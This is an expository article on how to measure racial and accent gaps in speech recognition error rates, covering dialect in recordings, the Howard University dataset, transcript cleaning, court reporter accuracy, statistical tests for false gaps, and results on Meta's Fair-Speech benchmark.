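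Princeville had the highest dialect density in the 2020 audit, but if its speakers used less dialect with their interviewers than they do in everyday conversation, the audit's figures are too low. The same effect could distort a racial comparison if white speakers chat with someone who talks like them while Black speakers answer a stranger who doesn't. The Black speakers' recordings would then contain less dialect than their ordinary conversation, and the measured gap would tend to be too small. Using interviewers from each group's own community would remove much of this distortion. So would recording pairs of friends, as the Edinburgh researchers did with their video calls.

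### Talking to a machine

Speaking to a device changes people's speech in a different way. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both adults and children drew out their utterances and raised their pitch when they addressed a smart speaker instead of a person. They did this even though misunderstandings were less common (16.7%) than in an earlier experiment with similar results (50%), so people seem to expect a machine to have trouble understanding them.

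Speakers whom machines often mishear can change their speech more. Garg and colleagues note that they may slow down or drop features of their dialect. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, one man said he had to "talk real clear, and don't use slang words like my regular talk". Linguists call this accommodation, and many Black Americans know it as code-switching, a broader term that also covers changing how they speak at work or school.

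As Liang and Wassink's survey suggested, accommodation makes a company's own recordings a poor test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system gets 12% of the words wrong when Black speakers talk naturally and 8% when they adjust their speech to suit it, while the rate for white speakers is 6% either way. The gap is 6 points in natural speech but only 2 points in the recordings that customers send in, because Black customers close the other 4 points by changing how they talk. The gap in those recordings could shrink over time without any improvement in the software, because more people had learned to adjust.

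The 2-point gap still matters because it describes the errors that customers currently get. A benchmark can measure both gaps by asking people to make each request twice, once as they would to a device and once as they would to a friend. The difference between the two error rates would be only a rough measure of how much the system relies on people changing how they speak, because people can't change every feature of their speech at will, as the Appalachian interviews suggested.

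### The Howard University and Google recordings

Courtney Heldreth, a researcher at Google, gave two reasons why the company couldn't simply use recordings from its products. Black users had changed their speech for the software so often that the recordings rarely contained natural African American English, and privacy rules limited what Google could collect. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that Google's dialect classifier had found some of this speech, but too little. So in September 2023 Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which would record new speech.

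Google paid for the project, supplied the infrastructure and conducted user research. Howard recruited the speakers, managed the transcription and kept the recordings. The team held events in several cities, where local Black panelists discussed culture, technology and AI. At the end of each event, the organisers invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. According to Howard University, Lucretia Williams, who led the project there, wanted people to be able to ask uncomfortable questions about data privacy at the events.

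More than 530 African Americans in 32 states took part. They answered open questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. The dataset, which Howard released in June 2025, contains about 600 hours of speech, compared with about 160 hours from 222 main speakers in the 2023 version of CORAAL.

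The method fits the aim well because open questions let people use their own grammar, and the events gave them a reason to trust the people asking. It is harder to know whether they spoke as they do at home, because they knew the recordings were for improving speech technology. The team could check this by measuring the dialect density of a sample and comparing it with that of interviews from the same cities.

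At the same rate of $599 each, a smaller benchmark with the 140 speakers needed to compare Black and white men and women would cost about $84,000 in speaker payments, before transcription and staff. That is a small sum for any of the companies in the 2020 audit.

Like CORAAL, the dataset includes only Black speakers, so it cannot be used on its own to measure a racial gap. That would require recording white speakers in the same states, with the same questions, equipment, payment and transcription rules.

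### Consent, ownership and access

Unlike the Howard dataset, CORAAL is open for anyone to download. Its licence allows free non-commercial use, and companies that want to use it commercially have to ask its editors. People interviewed specifically for the collection could choose whether to be named, and most asked to be named in the acknowledgements.

Consent is a harder question for the older interviews, because the Washington speakers of 1968 and 1969 talked to a linguist's research team and could hardly have foreseen that companies would one day test software on their voices. The editors name speakers from these earlier projects only with documented permission. Throughout the collection, they replaced names, addresses, schools and workplaces with tones. In a few cases they cut passages that speakers had agreed to share, including one graphic personal story.

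Bleeping out names protects people, but it also prevents researchers from testing a problem that Black users reported in the diary study and in Liang and Wassink's survey, where they complained that voice technology failed on names. Researchers building a new benchmark could ask people to read or say a list of invented contacts, so that no real person's name appears.

Howard, by contrast, owns its recordings outright and decides who may use them. Google has a licence to use them commercially, including to improve its products. Researchers at other historically Black colleges and universities can apply for access for specific projects, and Washingtonian reported in August 2025 that nobody else had access. Howard had put off a decision on wider release. In January 2026, Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence still said that teams from historically Black colleges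 had first access. *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, 2026) described the two partners in October 2026 as still using the dataset to improve speech recognition.

The restrictions reflect a reasonable worry about misuse, such as software that guesses race from a voice. Gloria Washington, the Howard professor who started the project with Heldreth, said in NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English* (2023) that Google had agreed not to try to find the speakers, and that any other company using the data would have to do the same. Williams has argued that researchers often gain more than participants from studies of vulnerable communities, which is one reason the team paid its participants.

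But the restrictions make the project less useful to the people it is meant to help. Black customers also use products from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and the only large technology company that can train on the recordings is the one that paid for them. Howard could ease this by licensing the dataset to other companies on the same terms, although each new licence would make compliance harder to check.

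For testing, restricted access is partly an advantage because it keeps companies from training on the test recordings. Researchers at historically Black colleges could use the Howard dataset to test recognisers from any developer except Google, whose recognisers would have to be tested on new speakers. They could run downloadable models such as Whisper on their own computers without sharing any recordings. Testing a commercial online service is harder because they would have to upload the recordings to the company's servers, after getting the speakers' consent and a promise from the company not to keep the audio.

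## Scoring the transcripts and testing whether a gap is real

To calculate error rates, researchers compare the recogniser's output with a human transcript and decide which differences count as errors. The transcript and the rules for counting errors can each widen or narrow the measured racial gap, even when the recogniser stays the same. Any two groups of people will also get somewhat different error rates by chance, so a benchmark needs a way to test whether a gap is real.

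### Cleaning rules

Word error rate treats a different spelling as a wrong word. This is a particular problem for African American English, because recognisers often write its words in a standard spelling that the human transcriber didn't use. Suppose someone says "when you tryna leave", and the transcriber writes exactly that:

| Machine's text | Scored against "when you tryna leave" | Scored after changing "tryna" to "trying to" |
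|---|---|---|
| when you trying to leave | 2 errors in 4 words, 50% | 0 errors in 5 words, 0% |
| when are you trying to leave | 3 errors in 4 words, 75% | 1 error in 5 words, 20% |

The first transcript has a 50% error rate only because of how the machine spells one word. The cleaning rule removes that error, while the "are" that the machine added to the second transcript still counts as an error.

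Koenecke and colleagues used rules like this in the 2020 audit. They changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts because none of the five systems spelled the word the way some speakers pronounced it. In the human and machine transcripts alike, they changed "tryna" to "trying to", "gonna" to "going to" and "cuz" to "cause". Without such rules, the racial gap would probably have been larger. If one group used a word like "tryna" once in every hundred words and each use cost two errors, the group's error rate would be about 2 points too high even if the machine had heard everything correctly. (These numbers are invented.)

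The audit team also deleted fillers such as "um" and "huh", and expletives, from the transcripts because systems handle them differently and some may omit them on purpose. This keeps a company's policy on swearing from counting as a recognition error. But speakers of African American English can use a form of the n-word to mean "I". If a cleaning list treats that word as an expletive, the rule deletes the subject of the sentence, and systems aren't penalized for getting it wrong.

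Place names were a smaller problem. The systems struggled with "Tarboro" and "Yurok" and regularly transcribed "Humboldt" as "humble", but the results hardly changed when the researchers removed every snippet with a hard-to-spell city name.

Cleaning goes too far when it changes grammar. If a rule turned "he be working" into "he is working", a system that wrote "he is working" would be marked correct even though it had lost the meaning "he usually works". The audit's published rules don't do this. A benchmark can let readers judge the cleaning by publishing its rules and scoring every system before and after. If cleaning cuts the racial gap from 12 points to 8, spelling and similar differences accounted for 4 points.

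### Who writes the reference transcript

Scoring also assumes that the human transcriber heard the speaker correctly. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the city's official pool. All of them had to be certified at 95% accuracy, but the certification relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

Nine native speakers of African American English from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each recorded 83 sentences that the researchers had taken from real speech. The sentences contained features such as habitual "be" and a missing "is". The court reporters heard each sentence twice, wrote it down, and then tried to paraphrase it in "classroom English". Jones and Kalbfeld give the results in an online article with the same title:

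| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed entirely correctly | 59.5% |
| Sentences in which errors changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

Elsewhere, the article reports that the reporters paraphrased inaccurately 77% of the time, which doesn't fit the 33% accuracy figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that 67% of the paraphrases were wrong, which is consistent with 33% accuracy.

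One reporter transcribed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man", and another transcribed "He don't eat meat" as "He's bindling me". Black reporters did not do significantly better overall than white ones. There was weak evidence that they understood the accents better, but they also struggled with the grammar, and they often told the researchers that they didn't talk that way.

The study had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't show how much of the error was due to dialect. The reporters also heard single sentences without the context of a trial. But they said the recordings were clearer than what they usually hear in court, and they had plenty of time.

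Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared how well private transcription services, which American lawyers and courts regularly use, transcribe Black English and Standard American English. Human and AI transcribers both made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally relevant ways.

Mistakes by a benchmark's transcribers can create a racial gap. Suppose they get 10% of Black speakers' words wrong and 3% of white speakers' words wrong. A perfect recogniser would then have measured error rates of roughly 10% and 3%, a gap of about 7 points.

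Transcribers can also hide a gap by correcting a speaker's grammar. If a transcriber changes "He a delivery man" to "He's a delivery man", a recogniser that writes what the speaker said is marked wrong on one word in four, while a recogniser that makes the same correction gets a perfect score. Mojarad and Tang measured some of their largest increases in error rate where "is" was missing, so a corrected transcript would hide some of the most important errors. CORAAL's transcripts avoid this because they keep the speaker's grammar.

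Hiring Black transcribers may help, but the Philadelphia results suggest it isn't enough. A benchmark should test its transcribers on the dialect first, whatever their race. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Philadelphia researchers oppose bringing in translators and argue that certification for court reporters should test accuracy in African American English.

It would also help to have two people independently transcribe some of the recordings and to publish how often they disagree for each group. If they disagree on 6% of Black speakers' words and 2% of white speakers' words, a 4-point gap in the system's error rates may come from the transcribers.

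Accents that speech recognizers transcribe poorly are not always hard for people to understand. In *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*, the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, but human raters showed no such bias.

### Errors that change the meaning

The court reporters got about 17% of the words wrong, but 40.5% of their sentences contained an error. In 31% of all sentences, or roughly three quarters of those with an error, the mistakes changed who did what, when or where. A lawyer can learn very little about this from the 17% word error rate.

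The errors also seem to have been concentrated in certain sentences. If errors fell at random, a reporter who gets 83% of words right would transcribe a six-word sentence perfectly only about a third of the time. The reporters did so almost 60% of the time, so they must have lost some sentences almost completely. This is a good reason to publish the share of unusable transcripts along with the average error rate, as the 2020 audit did.

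*Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) tests meaning directly. A language model generates two statements that a transcript supports and six that sound reasonable but go beyond it. The system under test should accept only the supported ones. The benchmark also checks whether a system interprets similar short utterances differently when they are spoken in different accents.

For "He a delivery man", a supported statement might be "The man makes deliveries". A transcript that read "he's Larry, man" would fail, while one that only added "is" would pass. But a language model that writes such statements may misinterpret the dialect, as most of Rickford's white listeners did with "She bin married", so people who speak the dialect would have to check the statements.

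Meaning can get lost even when the transcript is perfect. Some of the court reporters wrote down every word correctly but paraphrased the sentence wrongly. Jones and Kalbfeld also describe an appeal that depended on the meaning of "he finna shoot me", which is "he is about to shoot me". The judge made a mistake that better speech recognition would not have prevented, saying it was impossible to tell the tense without a form of "to be". Speakers of the dialect keep "was" when they mean the past, so the sentence can only be about the immediate future.

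Errors can also change what people think of the speaker, which word error rate doesn't measure. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) used AI to make versions of the same videos with American and Indian accents. Viewers rated both the speaker and the content lower when the subtitles contained errors.

None of these measures is ready to replace word error rate, which is easy to calculate and gives the same result every time. A reasonable compromise is to calculate word error rates for all the recordings and have people judge whether a sample of transcripts from each group preserves the speakers' meaning.

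### Measuring the size of the gap

With two groups, a benchmark can report the difference between their error rates or the ratio. With more groups, many researchers combine the gaps into one number. Patel and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. For a group with error rate b, and with b_min as the lowest rate of any group, the two basic measures are

difference = b − b_min

relative difference = (b − b_min) / b_min

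The overall bias is the average of either measure across the groups. Patel and colleagues calculated it for five Dutch systems, which they tested on children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers reading aloud:

| System | Average word error rate | Overall bias (difference) | Overall bias (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 40.0% | 23.2 points | 1.08 |
| Same, with sped-up and slowed-down copies | 38.6% | 23.4 points | 1.17 |
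| Same, with the copies and altered sound | 37.2% | 23.6 points | 1.28 |
| Whisper small | 42.9% | 21.1 points | 0.83 |
| Whisper small, trained further on Dutch | 42.3% | 24.5 points | 1.10 |

A relative bias of 1.08 means that the other groups' error rates averaged 108% higher than that of the best group, the native teenagers. Between the first system and the third, error rates fell for four of the five groups and barely changed for non-native adults. Both bias measures still rose, because the teenagers' error rate fell too. The unmodified Whisper had the lowest bias but the highest average error rate, so bias alone is a poor basis for choosing a system.

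The choice of reference group can matter even more. Some researchers compare each group with a "norm" group instead of the group with the lowest error rate. Patel and colleagues tried this with native Dutch adults like those in their training data. When people talked to a machine instead of reading, Whisper's overall bias was 18.9 points measured against the best group but only 1.6 points measured against the norm group. Whisper looked fair by the second measure because it had such a high error rate on the norm group (54.1%). That group's recordings were telephone conversations, so the comparison also mixed two kinds of speech.

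Using the group with the lowest error rate as the reference can make every other group's gap look too large. When a benchmark has many small groups, that group may have scored best only because of who happened to be recorded.

Patel and colleagues recommend the relative measure with the best group as the reference, and reporting the median and standard deviation of error rates. The relative measure is useful for comparing systems of different accuracy. But the median is a poor choice for a racial benchmark because it ignores the worst transcripts, where the 2020 audit found the largest disparity. The simplest solution is to publish each group's average error rate, number of speakers and share of unusable transcripts. Readers can then calculate the difference or the ratio themselves.

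### Systems that skip the transcript

Some systems produce no transcript to score. An audio language model, for example, takes in a recording and answers a question about it, gives advice or rates the speaker.

Such a model can understand every accent equally well and still treat some speakers worse, which word error rate would miss. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used voice cloning to give the same words six accents and played them to three models. Two of the three transcribed all the accents about equally well, but the answers still differed. An AI judge rated LFM2-Audio's answers to the Eastern European accent 0.59 points less helpful on average than its answers to the Southern British one. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was only 0.14 points. The models were similarly polite to every accent, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie, so a user would have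 had no obvious sign of worse treatment.

The result depends on the scoring method. When the same judge picked the best and worst answers from a set, no accent differed significantly from Mainstream US English.

*VIBE* (2026) used real recordings and repeated its accent test on a second collection with 24 speakers. By the paper's measure, the models' answers varied with accent more than four times as much when they gave advice as when they reviewed candidates. The ranking of models from most to least biased was similar in both collections (correlation 0.76), which is reassuring because one set of voices can easily produce a pattern by accident.

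Some tests find almost no gap between groups of speakers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested a model called Voxtral on spoken multiple-choice questions in American, British and Indian voices. It answered between 78.75% and 80.5% correctly, whatever the accent or gender of the voice. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, so option order mattered at least as much as accent. But a multiple-choice test with a right answer leaves a model much less room for bias than a request for advice or a rating.

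To test such systems for racial bias, researchers could have Black and white speakers say the same things and compare the models' answers or ratings. They would also need to test the models on natural dialect, because identical scripts leave out differences in grammar.

### Why a simple comparison finds false gaps

The simplest way to test a gap is to divide one group's word error rate by the other's and check whether the ratio could be 1. Researchers often do this with the bootstrap. They draw utterances at random from the recordings, allowing repeats, recalculate the ratio, and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the interval does not include 1, they call the gap statistically significant, which should happen about 5% of the time when there is no real gap.

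*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) shows that the bootstrap can find a gap where none exists far more often than it should. (This Liu is not the lead author of Meta's skin-tone study.) One reason is that the groups may differ in something else, such as age. Another is that the bootstrap treats every utterance as separate evidence. Someone who is hard to transcribe in one sentence will probably be hard to transcribe in the next, so fifty sentences from one person give much less evidence about a group than one sentence each from fifty people.

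### The model, term by term

Liu and colleagues proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which deals with both problems. It models the number of errors in each utterance. If a system gets 5% of words wrong, a ten-word utterance will contain 0.5 errors on average. This expected number is λ. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, then gives the probability of each possible number of errors. When λ is 0.5, there is a 61% chance of no errors, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of more. The distribution has no upper limit, which suits word errors because insertions can make them outnumber the words spoken.

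Longer utterances contain more errors, so the model multiplies a rate by N, the number of words in the reference transcript. It uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(λ) = log(N) + group effect

The group effect is the logarithm of the group's word error rate, so the model measures the gap between groups as a ratio. If the rate is 10% for white speakers and 15% for Black speakers, the difference between the two group effects is log(1.5).

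The researchers then add anything else that might change the error rate, such as the speaker's age or the type of microphone. Statisticians call these covariates:

log(λ) = log(N) + group effect + covariates

Suppose an old microphone has an effect of 0.1. Because the model works in logarithms, this multiplies the expected errors by e^0.1, or about 1.11, an 11% increase. The group effect now describes the gap between groups among speakers with the same kind of microphone.

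The last term gives every speaker a personal effect:

log(λ) = log(N) + group effect + speaker effect + covariates

The model assumes that speaker effects follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its spread from the data. If the standard deviation is 0.4, a speaker one standard deviation above average has about 1.5 times as many errors as a typical speaker in the group. Including speaker effects helps keep a few hard-to-transcribe people from looking like a difference between groups. The model is called "mixed-effects" because it combines the group effect, which the researchers want to measure, with speaker effects, which they treat as a random sample from a larger population.

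If a speaker with an effect of 0.4, from a group with a 5% error rate, says ten words into the old microphone, the expected number of errors is 10 × 0.05 × 1.49 × 1.11, or about 0.82. For a typical speaker in the same group on a better microphone, it is 0.5.

To test the gap, the researchers fit the model to the errors with and without the group effect. The gap is statistically significant if adding the group effect improves the fit by more than chance alone would be likely to.

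### How often each method raises a false alarm

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the two groups had the same underlying error rate of 5%. Each group had 5,000 utterances of ten words, and the researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, a confounder raised errors by 11% in the utterances it affected. In the other, speakers differed from one another. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method wrongly reported a gap:

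| Simulated data | Simple comparison | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder in 50% of each group's utterances | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Confounder in 60% of one group's and 40% of the other's | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Confounder in 70% and 30% | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| Confounder in 90% and 10% | 83.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 speakers per group, differing a little | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 speakers per group, differing a lot | 14.9% | 4.5% |
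| 100 speakers per group, differing a little | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 speakers per group, differing a lot | 42.6% | 5.2% |

The confounder produced only tiny false gaps. Even in the 90% and 10% case, the ratio averaged 1.084, which means error rates of about 5.5% and 5.05%. The gap was still statistically significant in the simple comparison 83% of the time, because 10,000 utterances are enough to detect such a small difference. Collecting more recordings of the same kind would make the false alarm more likely.

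The model's results are a best case, because the researchers generated the data with the same formulas that the model assumes. Real errors may cluster more than a Poisson distribution allows, as they did with the court reporters. A recogniser that drops or invents a whole sentence makes many errors at once. The speaker effect doesn't account for this clustering within one person's speech, so the model could still understate the uncertainty on real transcripts.

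The model can use every snippet, whereas the 2020 audit's matching discarded about half of them. But if only Black speakers used the old microphone, the model can't separate the effect of race from the effect of the microphone.

Adding dialect density as a covariate may make the racial gap disappear, because the statistical model then compares Black and white speakers who use the same amount of dialect. The speech recognition system would still make more errors for Black speakers. A racial benchmark should therefore report the gap first without dialect density, to show whom the errors affect, and then with it, to help explain them.

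### A gender gap that reversed

Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook readings. They trained a recogniser on its 960 hours of training speech and compared men with women on its two test sets. A ratio above 1 means more errors for men:

| Test set | Speakers | Ratio, simple comparison | Ratio, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Clean | 20 men, 20 women | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
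| Test-Other | 16 men, 17 women | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. By the simple comparison, the system was significantly better for men on one test set and significantly worse for men on the other. With the model, both intervals include 1, so neither gap is significant. Together the two sets had more than 5,500 utterances but only 73 speakers. Testing on so few speakers may also help explain why published studies often disagree about whether recognisers do worse for men or for women.

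On Test-Other, the data are compatible with men having anywhere from 7% fewer errors than women to 76% more, so we can't conclude from the model that the system treats men and women equally. A test with so few speakers would probably detect an error ratio as large as the 2020 audit's racial gap, about 1.8, but would usually miss a ratio of 1.3.

The researchers then tried to separate wording from sound by representing the words in each reference transcript as a list of 300 numbers and adding those numbers as covariates. Any remaining gap should come mostly from how people sound. The ratio fell from 1.28 to 1.19 on Test-Other and moved from 0.88 to 1.01 on Test-Clean, though none of these gaps was significant.

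The same approach could improve on the 206 matched phrases in the 2020 audit because it uses every recording. But it would work less well for dialect grammar, because the researchers averaged the numbers for the individual words, which loses the word order. "What he did?", one of the court reporters' test sentences, gets the same numbers as "what did he?"

### Enough speakers and fewer false findings

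In the simulation with 100 widely varying speakers per group, recording each person for longer helps little. A rough calculation from its settings puts the typical chance error in each group's rate at about 4.6% of that rate, while the simple comparison would put it at about 2%. Recording the same people for ten times as long would reduce the 4.6% only to about 4.2%, but spreading the original amount of speech over 500 people per group would reduce it to about 2.7%.

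The 2020 audit gives standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.4 points for Black speakers' average error rate and 0.3 points for white speakers'. These seem to treat each snippet as independent, although only 73 Black and 42 white people spoke the matched snippets. If people's error rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, as Herron and colleagues assumed in their sample-size example, the standard error of the racial gap would be about 2.9 points. The 16-point gap is more than five times as large, so chance in who was interviewed can't plausibly explain it.

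The gap between Washington and Rochester is less certain. With 39 and 13 speakers, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 11-point difference is a little over twice that, so it would only just pass the usual significance test.

Testing more gaps also makes false alarms more likely. If a benchmark runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and none of the gaps is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. At the same 5% risk, comparing 55 of Fair-Speech's 56 crossed groups with the remaining one would produce about three false alarms on average, even if the system were equally accurate for everyone.

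Researchers can guard against chance findings by naming the main comparison before testing, such as Black versus white speakers, and treating the rest as exploratory. They can also adjust the threshold for significance. *VIBE* controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported differences that are false, and most of the larger differences in its 24-speaker collection remained significant.

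A benchmark also needs a rule for when a system passes. "No significant gap" is a bad rule, because a company can meet it by testing very few people. A system with the wide interval found on LibriSpeech's Test-Other would pass, even though that interval includes the possibility of 76% more errors for men. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable ratio in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the limit were 1.25, the system would fail because its interval extends to 1.76, and the company would have to recruit more speakers, improve the system, or both. Meta has since applied this kind of model to Fair-Speech, which has many more speakers than either LibriSpeech test set.

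## What the existing benchmarks contain and show

Fair-Speech is one of several collections that researchers can use to compare error rates by race or accent. *Artie Bias Corpus* (Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues, 2020) is a rechecked selection of labelled recordings from Common Voice. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) is a test of speech recognition for police use. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of people asking a smart speaker for music. *FaiST* (Jahan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains speech from podcasts and online interviews.

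| Test set | Maker and year | Speakers | Labels | What people said | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | George Mason University, ongoing | 2,713 in the 2021 audit | First language, birthplace, age, sex | One paragraph, read aloud | Free online |
| CORAAL | University of Oregon, 2018, expanded 2023 | 222, all Black | Place, age, gender, sometimes class | Interviews | Free for non-commercial use |
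| Artie Bias Corpus | Artie, 2020 | 1,712 recordings | Accent, age, gender | Sentences, read aloud | Free for any use |
| Casual Conversations | Meta, 2021 | 3,011 | Skin tone, age, gender | Talk on video | Meta's licence |
| Fair-Speech | Meta, 2024 | 593 | Ethnicity, gender, age, income, first language | Voice commands in their own words | Meta's licence |
| FairLENS | Axon, Texas A&M and Rice, 2024 | About 2,300 | Race, regional accent, age, sex | Police scenes, mostly scripted | No download offered in the paper |
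| Sonos | Sonos, 2024 | 1,038, with race for 98 | Region, age, gender | Music commands, read aloud | Free for research |
| FaiST | Jahan and colleagues, 2025 | – | Race, ethnicity, national origin | Podcasts and interviews | – |
| Howard recordings | Howard University and Google, 2025 | Over 530, all Black | – | Answers to open questions | Google and historically Black colleges |

None of these datasets has long, unscripted speech from both Black and white Americans that was recorded in the same way and is free to download. FaiST comes close, and Jahan and colleagues found racial bias in all 18 recognisers they tested. But they took the white speakers from VoxCeleb, an older collection of celebrity interviews, so the two groups' recordings come from different sources, as in the 2020 audit.

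*Human voices communicating trustworthy intent* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) describes recordings of 96 white, Black and South Asian speakers, published for research on how listeners judge voices. Each speaker recorded 12 utterances, and each group has about 32 people if the split is even, so the set could show only a very large gap in error rates between groups.

### How Meta made Fair-Speech

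Fair-Speech's 593 paid speakers recorded 26,471 commands on mobile devices, about 45 each. The commands covered music, photos and video, utilities, notifications, messages, calls and dictation. The prompts were broad, such as asking people how they would search for a song. Veliche, Huang and colleagues explain that they avoided having people read because reading changes where people pause and makes them stumble over unfamiliar names. Ginjala and colleagues, however, described the speakers as reading prompted sentences. Because speakers chose their own words, a gap in Fair-Speech can come from wording as well as sound, unlike the gap on the 2020 audit's matched phrases.

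According to Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, none of the dataset's speakers live in Illinois, Texas or Washington State. Meta doesn't give a reason, but all three states have laws on collecting biometric data such as voiceprints. The dataset therefore has no speakers from Chicago or Houston, which have two of the largest Black populations among American cities.

Outside contractors transcribed each recording until three versions agreed, keeping colloquial and repeated words as spoken. Linguistic engineers at Meta settled the 10% on which the contractors never agreed. The team then compared the transcripts with the output of several speech recognisers and sent 650 doubtful transcripts to contractors with relevant cultural knowledge. A linguist checked 200 randomly chosen transcripts and found a word error rate of 1.47%.

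That is careful work, but 1.47% is more than a third of the 4% error rates of the best recognisers. Veliche, Huang and colleagues don't break it down by ethnic group, and a random sample of 200 recordings would include only about 59 by Black speakers. Meta also states that its transcribers all worked outside the United States and left out speech they couldn't make out. If they found African American English harder to understand, the set may be missing its most difficult recordings, which would make the measured gap too small. Extra mistakes in their transcripts would make it too large.

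### Error rates on Fair-Speech

Veliche, Huang and colleagues tested two of Meta's own models, which had learned from social media videos, and two versions of Whisper:

| Group | Speakers | Meta, 29,800 hours | Meta, over 2 million hours | Whisper small | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 82 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Black | 180 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| Hispanic | 63 | 7.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
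| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 8.1% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Native American | 105 | 7.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 22 | 6.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| White | 124 | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

With three of the four models, Black speakers had by far the highest error rate. Whisper large-v2 got 9.5% of their words wrong, compared with 4.0% of white speakers' words. Meta's larger model did as well as Whisper for white speakers, and its error rate for Black speakers was only slightly higher, at 4.9%.

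This is the strongest evidence so far that larger models could close the gap. The difference between Black and white speakers was 7.9 points with Meta's smaller model and 0.9 with its larger one. The larger model had about six times as many parameters and far more training speech, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from data. The social media videos may also include more Black speakers than Whisper's training recordings, but Veliche, Huang and colleagues don't report who was in the videos.

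They conclude that more data might not be enough, saying that all four models had trained on over a million hours and still showed gaps. At least two of the models had trained on less. Meta reports 29,800 hours for its smaller model, and OpenAI reports 680,000 for Whisper large-v2.

Results on the same recordings can also change a lot between versions of a system. Ginjala and colleagues later found that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 9.4% for white speakers on Fair-Speech, more than twice the 4.0% here for large-v2, while the rate for Black speakers barely changed. The newer version may be worse on short commands, or the two teams may have cleaned the transcripts differently.

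### Why men and native speakers did worse

Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women. Veliche, Huang and colleagues attribute the gender gap to women speaking in a more standard way. But most of the recordings by Black speakers come from men, so the gap could be largely racial.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gender gap race could explain. The six other ethnic groups together had an error rate of about 4.0%, weighting each group by its number of recordings. Suppose men had made every recording by a Black speaker and gender itself made no difference. Men would then have an error rate of about 7.6% and women about 4.0%, close to the real figures. Since some of the Black speakers are women, the racial mix alone can't produce the whole gap. The most likely explanation is that Black men had an error rate well above 9.5%, since they had the highest rate in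 the 2020 audit. Veliche, Huang and colleagues don't give separate rates for Black men and Black women, so their figures can't confirm this.

The matched comparisons by Herron and colleagues support the racial explanation. The researchers ran three other recognisers and dropped noisy recordings and a few speakers with extreme error rates. The gender gap faded, as did an odd age gap in which people aged 31 to 45 did worse than both younger and older adults. Only race still showed a significant difference, with Black speakers doing worse than average and white speakers doing better.

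The speakers with extreme error rates, some averaging above 100%, could also matter. If several of them were Black men, they would raise the rates for both men and Black speakers, and Herron and colleagues' filter would have removed part of the gender gap by removing them.

The gap between native and second-language speakers has a similar explanation. Whisper large-v2's error rate was 6.1% for native speakers and 3.8% for everyone else, the reverse of what most studies find. If all the Black speakers are native speakers, they made about 36% of the native recordings, and excluding them lowers the native error rate to about 4.2%, which removes most of the gap. Herron and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing ethnic groups among native speakers, where only Black speakers had a higher error rate than the rest.

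This doesn't show that recognisers handle second-language English well in general. Fair-Speech has 111 second-language speakers with many different first languages, and they were comfortable enough in English to take a paid job recording commands. There were large gaps in the Dutch tests, which included beginners.

### A regression that disagrees with the raw error rates

Veliche, Huang and colleagues also applied the mixed-effects Poisson regression to the results of Meta's larger model. The regression estimated white speakers' error rate at 0.51 times Black speakers' rate, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.57. But the raw rates, 4.03% for white speakers and 4.90% for Black speakers, give a ratio of 0.82. The regression estimated Hispanic speakers' error rate at 0.54 times Black speakers' rate, although Hispanic speakers' raw rate was slightly higher.

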